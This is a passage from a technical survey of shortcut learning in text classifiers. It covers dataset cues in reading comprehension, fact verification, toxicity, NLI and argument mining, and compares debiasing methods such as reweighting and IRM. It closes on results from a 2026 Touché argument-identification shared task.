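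Some of the comparisons also depend on how weak the full model was. On one of the 20 artificial tasks in bAbI, a fifth collection, a model given only the passage scored 60%, while the same type of model given both the passage and the question scored 39%. Since the question can only add information, the full model must have failed to learn the task.

In Who-did-What, the answer is a person's name. Guessing among the candidates would be right roughly 30% of the time, but a model given only the passage reached 52%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset uses anonymous markers in place of names to prevent this, and models given partial inputs did much worse on it.

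SQuAD did best, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. The question-only score was very low partly because the model had to pick the right answer from among random words and the answers to other questions. SQuAD could still contain cues that involve both the question and the passage, such as words that the question shares with one sentence of the passage. But the suspected shortcut of ignoring one of the two clearly does not work on SQuAD. These models predate BERT, but the newer ones that Elazar and colleagues tested on SQuAD2.0, the dataset's successor, also passed in most cases.

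### Fact verification and stance

In fact verification, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to judge it. In the FEVER dataset, annotators created false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) found that 83% of the training claims containing "did not" had the label "refutes", as did 88% of those with "failed to". BERT got 61.7% of the labels right from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

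A model might use knowledge from pretraining to identify some false claims. To estimate how much such knowledge helped, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, first with pretrained word vectors and then with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the pretrained vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so knowledge stored in the pretrained vectors accounts for little of the classifier's success.

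To test models that see the evidence as well as the claim, researchers wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each of 239 FEVER examples. In one example, the original claim says that Aristotle spent time in Athens, and the evidence confirms it. The new claim says that he did not visit Athens, and the new evidence is an invented statement that he never went there. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, so every claim is supported once and contradicted once. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on this symmetric test. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar drop, from 85.6% to 55.1%.

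A classifier that ignores the evidence gets exactly two of the four pairs right. But the reported score appears to cover only the three new pairs in each set. If such a classifier had the original pair right, it would get only one of those three right, or 33%. BERT's 58.3% would then show that it uses the evidence considerably, even though the drop is large. BERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia, so some of the drop may come from it giving less weight to invented evidence that contradicts what it learned there. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the labels, so ambiguity explains little of the drop.

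A high claim-only score is a problem only if the other part of the input should decide the answer. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) finds that RoBERTa does better on two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, when given only the claim, but the second sentence in those datasets is not evidence. On FEVER, adding the evidence raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 61.5% to 88.9%.

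Stance detection has a similar weakness, since a model might label a text as for or against a target without using the target itself. RoBERTa's performance dropped only slightly on the PERSPECTRUM contrast set, which is evidence against this, but the result comes from one model and one small set of edits.

### Abusive language, sentiment and preference data

In abusive language detection, average accuracy hides the reliance on identity terms that Ravuru and Srivastava found with their edits. BERT classified 92.6% of the CivilComments test data correctly, but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups defined by a comment's label and the identity it mentions. RoBERTa beat BERT by 22 points on HANS, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 55.7%, so better pretraining evidently helps with some shortcuts and not others.

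The most obvious cues can also distract from the more harmful ones. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their association with toxicity, the top ten were all insults, so a search limited to those words would have missed every identity term.

In sentiment classification, rebalancing the training data for lists of evaluative words lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews only from 92.1% to 91.9%. This fits the result of the edits, but it does not rule out that BERT uses cues outside the lists, such as directors' names.

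Ravuru and Srivastava found cues in RewardBench2, a preference dataset, but did not test any reward model (a model that scores chatbot answers) on them. In the safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every answer with that pattern was preferred. This cue may be largely legitimate, because a refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request. In the mathematics section, the cue was a teacher-like opening, and in the factuality section it was the use of headings, which do not make an answer more accurate. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues had a significant association with the preferred answer.

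### One change, many tasks

The studies so far use different tests, so we can't rank the tasks from their results. Two studies allow a fairer comparison because each makes the same change across most of GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) deleted one class of words at a time and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the result. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each example and tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT without retraining them.

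| Task | Whole text | No nouns | No verbs | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 64.1 | 34.3 | 20.2 | 50.7 |
| RTE: does one text entail another? | 70.0 | 47.3 | 65.3 | 75.7 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 90.1 | 63.5 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| MNLI: entailment, contradiction or neutral? | 87.9 | 77.5 | 80.3 | – |
| QNLI: does a text answer the question? | 92.6 | 82.0 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
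| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 91.3 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 83.2 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 88.7 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 83.9 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 94.6 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 84.0 |

The first three columns of scores come from Talman and colleagues, and the middle two are for models trained and tested on the reduced text. CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies. The last column comes from Pham and colleagues, who used only examples that a model had already classified correctly and balanced the labels, so a score of 100 means that shuffling changed none of the model's predictions and 50 is chance. For STS-B, the correlation before shuffling was 89.7.

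Scores held up best on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and MRPC. They fell most on CoLA, because a grammatical sentence usually becomes ungrammatical when its words are shuffled or its verbs removed. A model that then labels it unacceptable is correct but is marked wrong. Models also make real mistakes on CoLA. According to *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), a BERT-based model accepted 114 of 967 sentences after their two-word chunks were reordered, and 185 after three-word chunks were reordered.

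A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. A model that always answered "paraphrase" on MRPC would score about 68%, because that is the share of pairs that are paraphrases. Removing nouns reduces RoBERTa's margin over that baseline from roughly 20 points to 12, a loss of about two fifths. On SST-2, where the labels are nearly balanced, RoBERTa loses only about an eighth of its margin. The RTE result without nouns is worse than guessing, which suggests that training failed on this small dataset.

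Talman and colleagues also investigated which clues the models could still use. Without its nouns, one review reads "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is nonsense but clearly negative. A sentiment dictionary gave the right answer for half of the noun-free reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly. In MRPC, 76% of the correctly classified pairs still contained a synonym or other paraphrase. RoBERTa can also recover some missing words. It guessed a hidden noun correctly 15% of the time when other nouns were also missing, and a hidden verb 31% of the time when the other verbs were missing.

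These results show that many examples can be classified without the missing words, but they don't show that the models used spurious cues. The word "awful", for example, is legitimate evidence of sentiment. Shuffling doesn't remove all such evidence either, since most readers would still recognise praise in a scrambled review. Pham and colleagues argue that a model with real understanding should reject shuffled text or guess at random, but the models had learned only to choose one of the normal labels.

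Results on STS-B depend heavily on the choice of test. Word order hardly affects the models' correlation, and verbs add only about four points to it, but removing nouns lowers it by more than 26 points. Pham and colleagues also swapped just two nouns in each sentence, which can change its meaning but leaves it grammatical, and the correlation again fell by less than a point. Judging by these tests, the models mainly compare which things two sentences mention and make little use of how the sentences relate them.

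### One task, several datasets

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair from several inference datasets, with every word in both sentences moved out of its original place. In their best-known result, RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one version of 98.7% of MNLI pairs. This is much less surprising than it sounds, because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

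A better measure is the share of shuffled versions that RoBERTa still labelled correctly, counting only pairs it had classified correctly before shuffling. On MNLI this was 71%, compared with 33% for guessing and 100% for a model that ignores word order. On a Chinese dataset it was 73%, so the effect is not limited to English.

The corresponding figure for the first part of another inference dataset, ANLI, was only 39%. ANLI's annotators wrote hypotheses specifically to fool a trained model, which removed many of the easy cues. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, found a similar contrast when they deleted nouns from the test data:

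| Dataset | Model | Whole text | No nouns | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 83.7% | 69.8% | 72% |
| ANLI, first part | RoBERTa-large | 73.8% | 43.7% | 26% |

They conclude that ANLI is the better dataset. The difference is large, but the models are not the same, and a lower score after deleting words is not always a good sign. If a dataset's shortcut were in its nouns, removing them would also lower the score, just as deleting function words did for AEC. The shuffling result supports their conclusion more clearly. Shuffling reduced accuracy on the first part of ANLI to 35.5%, close to chance, so few of its labels follow from the words without their order. The level of shortcut learning therefore differs between natural language inference datasets.

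Sinha and colleagues also gave two experts 200 shuffled MNLI pairs, chosen because RoBERTa had labelled them correctly. The experts got 58% and 38% right. The experiment shows that people find the task hard, but selecting the pairs this way greatly exaggerates the gap between people and the model.

### The tasks side by side

The last column in this table rates the evidence by whether it shows that the cue is present, sufficient or used.

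| Task and dataset | Suspected cue | Main result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI | Hypothesis repeats the premise's words | BERT scores 4–16% where the rule fails | Use shown |
| Fact verification, FEVER | Negation and other wording of the claim | 61.7% from claims alone; full BERT falls from 86.2% to 58.3% | Partly sufficient; use shown |
| Toxicity, CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | Removing them lowers BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43–52 points | Use shown |
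| Argument mining, UKP | Content words, including topic words | 97% of the above-chance score remains without function words | Sufficient; use only suggested |
| Reading, Children's Book Test | Sentence around the gap | 56.9% without the story, 55.2% with it (prepositions) | Sufficient, but partly legitimate |
| Reading, SQuAD | Question or passage alone | F1 of 4.0 or 14.8, compared with 79.1 | Not sufficient |
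| Stance, PERSPECTRUM | Wording that ignores the claim | Accuracy falls from 90.3% to 85.7% after edits | Present at most; little sign of use |
| Sentiment, SST-2 and IMDb | Lists of evaluative words | Removing them changes BERT's probability by under 1 point | Present; no use found |
| Preference data, RewardBench2 | Refusals, headings, length | Odds ratio of up to 161 | Present; no model tested |

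### Why there is no single figure

We can't use such a table to estimate how many text classifiers rely on shortcuts, because its rows are not a random sample. McCoy and colleagues chose their three rules because MNLI contains few exceptions to them. The GLUE studies were less selective, but both left out WNLI. One excluded it because the WNLI test data were built to defeat simple cues, and the other because models barely beat chance on it. Boglioni and colleagues say they studied only inference because other tasks lack dedicated out-of-distribution tests. Inference, the task with the most documented shortcuts, is therefore also the task with the most tests for them.

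Because of publication bias, the literature may overstate how common shortcuts are among datasets that researchers have checked for them and understate it among the rest. A search that finds no shortcut makes a less interesting paper, and the negative result for sentiment appeared only as a control in a larger study. Kaushik and Lipton also suspect that researchers who introduce a dataset have a better chance of publication if they leave out unfavourable baselines.

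It's also unclear what a prevalence figure should count. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and only 0.6% of them fall under the first HANS rule. A model that always followed that rule would get 261 of those pairs wrong, which is less than 0.1% of the data. The shortcut therefore causes a negligible number of errors on MNLI, though it is a serious problem on sentences with the same words and a different meaning. How common the effect is also depends on the model, since RoBERTa does better than BERT on HANS and worse on comments about identity groups.

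Planting cues in the data avoids some of these problems. Grunenwald and colleagues planted them in three ways: the label produced the cue, a hidden factor influenced both, or the selection of examples made the two occur together. FEVER's negations resemble the first case, because annotators wrote "did not" to make a claim false. Models given standard training learned the shortcut every time. But because the researchers set the strength of each cue, the experiment measures how susceptible the models are, not how often such cues occur in ordinary datasets.

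Counting cues automatically across datasets would not show how common shortcut learning is, because the same words can be spurious in one task and legitimate in another. "Did not" should not determine whether a claim about Aristotle is true, but "did not enjoy it" is a good reason to call a review negative. Even within RewardBench2, an apology may be part of a proper refusal in the safety section but irrelevant to whether an answer in another section is correct.

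## Changing the training to reduce reliance on shortcuts

Researchers can also test whether a shortcut contributes to a model's failures by weakening that shortcut during training. If the model then does better on new data, the shortcut was probably part of the reason it failed. But a new training method usually changes several things at once, such as the amount of data or the number of training steps, and any of these could have caused the improvement.

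### WRAP: pretraining with the topic hidden

The most direct attempt in argument mining to reduce reliance on shortcuts through training is WRAP, the model that did best in the 17-by-17 matrix of training and test sets. In *BERTweet's TACO Fiesta*, Feger and Dietze (2024) built it from BERTweet, a relative of RoBERTa that was pretrained on English tweets. They pretrained it further on TACO, a dataset of 1,734 tweets on six topics that annotators sorted into four classes. A "Reason" tweet contains both an inference and information, a "Statement" contains only an inference, a "Notification" contains only information, and a "None" tweet contains neither. "Reason" and "Statement" tweets count as arguments.

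Feger and Dietze first made an altered copy of each tweet. Software masked names and topic keywords, and BERTweet predicted words to fill the gaps. They also inserted, swapped or deleted about 10% of the words at random. In one example, "Elon Musk ready with 'Plan B' if Twitter rejects his offer" became "Wenger ready with 'Plan B' as Wenger rejects his offer". This removed the topic but also changed "if" to "as", so the procedure affects more than topic words.

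They then trained the model on pairs of altered tweets. The model turns each tweet into a vector, and the distance between two vectors is D = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂), which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The contrastive loss for a pair is

L = ½ · Y · D² + ½ · (1 − Y) · max(0, m − D)²

where Y is 1 if the tweets share a class and 0 if they don't, and the margin m is 0.5. Two tweets of the same class at a distance of 0.4 have a loss of 0.08, which training can lower by pulling them together. Two tweets of different classes have the same loss at a distance of 0.1, and training pushes them apart until they reach 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. A "Reason" tweet about Brexit therefore has to end up near one about *Squid Game* and away from a "Notification" about Brexit, so sorting the tweets by topic would not reduce the loss.

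To separate the effect of the altered tweets from that of the loss, Feger and Dietze also trained BERTweet on the altered tweets with ordinary cross-entropy. After fine-tuning on the original tweets, the models had the following macro F1 scores for detecting an inference, which in TACO means detecting an argument:

| Model | All topics in training | Test topic held out |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.845 | 0.832 |
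| BERTweet, cross-entropy on altered tweets | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| WRAP | 0.866 | 0.863 |

The second model lost more performance on a held-out topic than plain BERTweet did, so hiding the topic words did not by itself make the model less dependent on topic. WRAP lost almost nothing, but this is only limited evidence for the contrastive loss, because five of the six topics had already appeared in WRAP's extra pretraining. Feger and Dietze withheld only abortion from that pretraining, and on that topic they tested whether the vectors separated same-class pairs from different-class pairs. WRAP's F1 was 0.738, slightly below the 0.747 of the model with ordinary training on the altered tweets.

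### The overlap with TACO

The same overlap affects WRAP's results in the matrix, because TACO is one of the 17 test sets. According to *WRAPresentations*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, the extra pretraining used 60% of a set of 925 tweets from the five topics for training. Those 555 tweets are about a third of TACO. The altered copies were close to the originals, with an average distance of about 0.08, and the loss used the original class labels.

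Feger and Dietze kept the altered tweets for pretraining and the originals for evaluation. This prevents a model from memorising the exact wording of test tweets, but WRAP could still learn what TACO's annotators counted as an inference. A version of WRAP fine-tuned on student essays therefore has an advantage over BERT on TACO. Feger and Dietze also released a finished classifier for TACO's four classes. Feger and colleagues do not say whether they started from that classifier or from the pretrained model. If they used the classifier, the overlap would be even larger.

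WRAP had the best score in 133 of the matrix's 289 cells, or 46%, compared with 58 cells for BERT. TACO is the training or test set in 33 cells. Even if WRAP led in all of those, it would still lead in 100 of the other 256, or 39%, which is well above the 25% we would expect from four equally good models. The overlap therefore can't explain all of WRAP's lead.

WRAP's lead is less certain when models are trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth. WRAP averages 0.664 and RoBERTa 0.651, a lead of 0.013. About half of that lead comes from TACO, where WRAP scores 0.76 and RoBERTa 0.65. Without TACO, the lead shrinks to 0.007, with a standard error of about the same size, so it could easily be due to chance.

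The comparison also lacks plain BERTweet. WRAP differs from BERT and RoBERTa in both its original pretraining and the contrastive step, so its lead could come from either. If the lead came from knowledge of informal online language, it should be larger on online debates, but in the 16-dataset test WRAP's average lead over RoBERTa is about as small on the six online-debate datasets as on the ten other datasets apart from TACO. A better test would add plain BERTweet and repeat the contrastive pretraining with tweets or sentences that appear in none of the test sets. Until then, WRAP is weak evidence that hiding the topic improves transfer.

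### Training on many datasets

Training on several datasets can reduce reliance on shortcuts without a list of topic words. A word that is associated with arguments in one dataset may have no association with them in another, or the opposite one, so each dataset can supply counterexamples to the shortcuts in the others. In Feger and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 16 datasets averaged 0.63 to 0.66 on the dataset left out, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for models trained on a single dataset. The single-dataset averages include 17 tests in which a model was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so the improvement on unseen datasets is about 0.01 larger than these figures show.

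Feger and colleagues conclude that joint training reduces reliance on shortcuts, partly because BERT and RoBERTa lost more from the deletion of function words after joint training than before. But their scores were also further above chance, so they had more to lose. The table gives the improvement from joint training with and without function words, and the share of the above-chance score that each model lost when they were deleted:

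| Model | Gain, whole sentences | Gain, content words only | Share lost, single dataset | Share lost, 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 45% | 25% |
| BERT | 0.06 | 0.05 | 25% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0% | 20% |
| DistilBERT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 17% | 8% |

The percentages are rough because they come from scores with only two decimals. Still, only RoBERTa lost a larger share after joint training. Most of the improvement also appears when the text contains no function words, so it cannot depend mainly on learning how words like "because" connect a claim to a reason. The models may have learned content words that are useful in many datasets, such as verbs of opinion.

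It is also unclear whether the variety of the data or its quantity produced the improvement. The joint models trained on 16,320 sentences instead of 1,020. With the same batch size and three passes through the data, they also made about 1,530 weight updates instead of 96. Longer training alone could help, since BERT keeps learning exceptions to a cue after its benchmark score has levelled off. However, more data is not always better. On ABSTRCT, the medical abstracts, BERT scored 0.82 after training on only 1,020 sentences from SCIARK, but 0.74 after joint training.

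Two experiments that Feger and colleagues did not run would separate these explanations. One would take 64 sentences from each of the 16 datasets, which keeps the variety but reduces the total to about 1,020. The other would take 16,320 sentences from a single source. UKP and USELEC, the collection of presidential debates, are both large enough for this, even with balanced labels.

In an earlier attempt to combine datasets, Jakobsen and colleagues added other datasets to UKP as extra tasks. The scores hardly changed, and the models did not consistently shift weight from content words to argument words. The researchers describe the best result as a 35% error reduction relative to a model that also trains on the test topic, but by their published averages, it closes only about 9% of the gap to that model.

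The output layer may explain the difference. In this kind of multi-task training, each dataset has its own output layer on top of shared internal layers, so the model can use "vaccine" as a cue for one dataset and "guns" for another without conflict. When 16 datasets share one output layer, a cue that works on only one of them produces errors on the others. This explanation is untested, and the two studies also differ in their test data. Jakobsen and colleagues tested on a new topic from UKP, whose other seven topics were already in the training data, so there was less room for improvement.

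### Reweighting the examples

Other methods leave the data as they are but change how much each example counts. The best-known version pairs the main model with a bias-only model, which has access only to the suspected cues. During training, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result. With two labels, the combined probability of the correct label is

p = p_b · p_m / (p_b · p_m + (1 − p_b)(1 − p_m))

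where p_b comes from the bias-only model and p_m from the main model. Suppose the main model is undecided, at 0.5. If the cue points to the correct label and the bias-only model gives that label 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9. The pull on the main model, which is proportional to 1 − p, is then only 0.1. If the cue points the wrong way and p_b is 0.1, the pull is 0.9. The exceptions therefore count nine times as much as the examples that the cue explains. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model.

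This approach addresses the problem, from the theory of shortcut learning, that a model learns a shortcut from many ordinary examples and has only a few exceptions to correct it. It worked in tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, where BERT gained over 11 percentage points on HANS and lost about one on MNLI. But someone has to know the cues, or at least build a weak model that is likely to learn them.

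A small loss in overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kinds of errors a classifier makes. In toxic comment detection, Ravuru and Srivastava compared this method using their own patterns, many of which concern identity groups, with the same method using single insulting words. Their patterns suppressed the link between identity and toxicity, so BERT wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identity groups but missed more toxic comments about each. A classifier that learns to discount "guns" might similarly label fewer descriptions of guns as arguments but miss more of the arguments about them.

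Some methods find the exceptions to a shortcut without a list of cues. Just Train Twice trains a model normally, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the model got wrong. This relies on the assumption that most errors are exceptions to a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use the method for toxicity detection because BERT got too few training examples wrong, about 3%. When they trained BERT this way on MNLI, its accuracy on SNLI fell from 80.1% to 75.4%. The assumption would be risky for UKP, where two experts disagreed on 14% of the labels they checked. Many of the model's errors there may be sentences with disputable labels, and the method would give those sentences extra weight.

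### Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

Group methods divide the training data by cue and label. In argument mining, sentences could be divided into four groups according to whether they name the topic and whether they are arguments. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all sentences, which a model can keep low while doing badly on a small group. Worst-group training minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. It needs a group label for every training sentence, so researchers have to identify the cue beforehand.

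Training that emphasises difficult groups may help with more than the cue that defines them. This is useful in practice, but it means that an improvement does not prove the chosen cue was the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava tested a method that combines a worst-group loss with constraints on the model's vectors, using groups based on negation. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 59.6%, even though HANS was built to test word overlap. The MNLI score was again about one point lower than with ordinary training.

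Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) proposed a method that needs less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They keep the internal layers of a trained model fixed and retrain only the output layer on data with groups of equal size. This can work if the vectors produced by the internal layers already contain the information needed for the right answer, and the output layer has merely given the shortcut too much weight. If the method succeeds, that is evidence that the problem was in the output layer.

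Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining the last layer helped BERT on toxicity, though average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%. On MNLI, retraining only lowered accuracy. They suggest that the output layer alone cannot correct for syntactic patterns. If the same is true of the connection between a claim and its reason, retraining the last layer will not help much in argument mining.

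A harsher method removes the cue from the vectors altogether. This lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points. The directions that carry word overlap and negation evidently also carry information that the task requires. Even an ideal reader would use negation.

### Adding counterfactual examples

Researchers can also add counterexamples to the training data by having people or language models edit existing texts so that the label changes but most of the wording stays the same. The editors need to know what determines the label, but not which shortcut a model uses.

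Adding training examples to reduce reliance on shortcuts has had mixed results. BERT quickly learned the templates of the HANS dataset this way but improved much more slowly on paraphrases. Niven and Kao suspected that their negated claims had only taught BERT new cues.

Joshi and He (2022) explain part of the problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Editors change only some of the words that affect the label, so a model can learn to rely on those words and neglect other evidence. For example, if editors always turn an argument into a non-argument by deleting the clause after "because", the model will learn to look for "because" and may then do worse on arguments without a marker. The edits can also strengthen existing spurious correlations.

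WRAP's edits are the reverse, because they change a tweet's topic and are supposed to keep its label. Making them requires a list of topic words. Ordinary training on the edited tweets raised BERTweet's score from 0.845 to 0.867 when all topics were in the training data, but by only half as much on held-out topics. If the edits had worked mainly by removing a topic shortcut, we would expect the larger improvement on held-out topics.

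### Penalising unstable cues

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It requires training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the cue is reliable to different degrees while the real evidence stays equally reliable. The usual version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ + λ · (dRₑ/dw)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all of the model's scores. The derivative is taken at w = 1. It is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

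Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses only the cue and trains on both will learn a confidence of 80%, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. Its total loss is 1.00. A classifier that uses evidence from the text that is right 75% of the time in both environments has a total loss of 1.12, so ordinary training selects the cue classifier. But the cue classifier's squared derivatives add up to 0.038, while the text classifier's are zero. Multiplying these sums by λ = 10 and adding them to the losses gives 1.38 for the cue classifier and 1.12 for the text classifier, so training with the penalty selects the text classifier.

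Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on their three kinds of planted shortcut. In the label-generated and confounded cases, the cue was an inserted word. In the selection case, it was an existing feature, and they kept more of the examples in which it agreed with the label. The strength of each shortcut differed between two training environments, and the final test reversed it completely. Both methods trained only a linear output layer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

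| Origin of the shortcut | Texts | Cost of IRM on ordinary data (points) | Reversed shortcut, standard training | Reversed shortcut, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 5.6 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | News | 4.1 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | Film plots | 2.2 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounded | Book reviews | 3.6 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounded | News | 11.7 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
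| Confounded | Film plots | 2.2 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 5.5 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | News | 4.5 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Film plots | 7.8 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM helped in every case, so its success does not depend on how the shortcut arose. The average improvement was about 51 points for label-generated shortcuts, 25 for those caused by selection, and 22 for confounded ones. IRM differed from the method it was compared with only in its penalty on unstable cues, so this is much cleaner evidence that the shortcut caused the failures than anything available for WRAP or joint training.

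A complete reversal is an extreme test, but we can estimate the effect of a milder change for the label-generated shortcut in book reviews. If the cue agrees with 80% of the labels in the ordinary data (the average of the two environments), the classifier from standard training must be right on about 99% of the reviews where cue and label agree and 12% of those where they disagree. The IRM classifier is right on about 78% and 67%. On new data where the cue is uninformative because it agrees with only half the labels, standard training would score about 55% and IRM about 73%. Standard training would do better if the cue still agreed with more than about 73% of the labels.

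Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. Standard training did worst on similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, averaging 28% for the five closest pairs and 58% for the five most distant. This fits the theory that models rely on shortcuts most when the proper evidence is hard to extract. Arguments and non-arguments on the same topic are also hard to tell apart.

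The results were less favourable when the cue had a meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers associated Morgan Freeman's name with praise and Adam Sandler's with criticism. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Those reviews contain no planted shortcut, so the model had become worse at classifying reviews from their content. With λ = 10, accuracy over all the test conditions rose only from 73.9% to 74.5%. Choosing λ well therefore requires some data in which the shortcut fails.

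The success of IRM with a linear output layer may not carry over to full fine-tuning. A model with enough parameters can fit every training example with high confidence. The loss and its derivative then both approach zero in each environment, and the penalty no longer discourages reliance on shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues also recount that in earlier work on natural language inference, IRM brought little benefit when the environments were MNLI's genres, but did better when researchers made the environments differ in a known bias. Researchers may therefore still need to know what the shortcut is before they can choose useful environments.

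The 17 argument datasets would be awkward to use as environments for IRM because they differ in their definitions of an argument as well as in their cues. IRM might discard legitimate evidence that is reliable under one definition but not under another. UKP's eight topics would suit the method better because they share a definition. IRM would still miss a shortcut based on a word like "reactor" if the word occurred in only one topic, because its reliability could not vary between environments. IRM could discourage a classifier from using the broader rule that a sentence naming the subject of a controversy is probably an argument, provided that the rule works better for some topics than for others.

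## Prompted large language models and the 2026 shared task

The classifiers that took shortcuts in these experiments learned them from a benchmark's labels. A prompted large language model gets an instruction, the text to classify and sometimes a few labelled examples, and answers without any change to its weights. It could have learned from UKP's training sentences that "guns" goes with arguments only if those sentences were in its pretraining data. But pretraining may have given it other misleading associations, and it can pick up cues from the examples in the prompt.

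The most useful comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models comes from a shared task that the argumentation lab Touché ran in spring 2026, with Feger among the organisers. A shared task is a competition in which the organisers give every team the same data and score the answers against hidden labels.

### One set of tweets, three sets of labels

In Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), teams had to decide whether a sentence was an argument. They could train on 1,700 sentences from each of ten datasets, all among the 17 that Feger and colleagues had compared. Where available, they also received each sentence's source text and the dataset's annotation guidelines. A system could therefore use each dataset's definition of an argument, which BERT did not have in the earlier transfer tests.

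The ranking used 340 other sentences, all from TACO, the Twitter dataset. Each has its original label and two new ones, which follow the guidelines of PE (student essays) and USELEC (presidential debates), for a total of 1,020 test items. *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) describes the task as predicting whether sentences would be annotated as arguments "under different annotation guidelines", so the correct label for a tweet can change with the guidelines.

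When a classifier trained on essays fails on tweets, the cause may be the new text or a new definition of an argument. Tweets relabelled under the essay guidelines make it possible to test these causes separately. They share a definition with the essays, so comparing the two shows the effect of the text. The effect of the definition can then be measured by comparing results on the same tweets under the essay guidelines and under TACO's own.

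The separation isn't perfect. The organisers documented some deviations from the original guidelines, and new annotators may read the same rules differently. The three definitions are also fairly similar. All centre on claims or conclusions and, unlike UKP's, none requires a reason, so the definition changes less than in many of the earlier transfer tests.

### The reversal

Eight runs from four teams entered the ranking. The table gives average macro F1 on the test sentences of the ten known datasets and on the tweets under all three definitions:

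| System | Team | Known datasets | New tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extracted context | Context-Awakens | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Refined prompts, best model | arginvariant | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| Refined prompts, Gemma-2-27B | arginvariant | 0.753 | 0.783 |
| Routing by dataset, hybrid | The Wildcards | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Routing by dataset, local | The Wildcards | 0.806 | 0.769 |
| Refined prompts, Gemma-3-27B | arginvariant | 0.653 | 0.756 |
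| Fine-tuned RoBERTa with guideline summaries | Code-Doctors | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B with guideline information | The Wildcards | 0.815 | 0.594 |

The fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored highest on the known datasets and lowest on the tweets. Assuming that guessing scores about 0.5, its margin above chance on the tweets was only 30% of its margin on the known datasets, compared with half for RoBERTa. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tweets than on the known datasets.

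Mistral-7B has over 60 times as many parameters as BERT, but it averaged 0.815 on the known datasets, almost the same as the 0.816 that Feger and colleagues got from the best of their four small models. The extra capacity evidently helped little there, perhaps because disputable labels limit what any model can score. It didn't help with the tweets either, where the much smaller RoBERTa did better.

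The reversal is clearest at the extremes. Over all eight runs, the Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.48, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few runs. The two routing systems are exceptions that do well in both columns. On six of the ten known datasets, their scores match the fine-tuned Mistral's to four decimals, so they probably sent those sentences to that model and used something else for the tweets. Routing is sensible when the source of each sentence is known, as it was here. But the good scores in the two columns then come from different classifiers, so they don't show that one model has learned a general notion of argument.

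### New text or new definition

The detailed scores allow the comparison for which the organisers relabelled the tweets:

| System | Essays, essay rules | Tweets, essay rules | Debates, debate rules | Tweets, debate rules | Tweets, TACO rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
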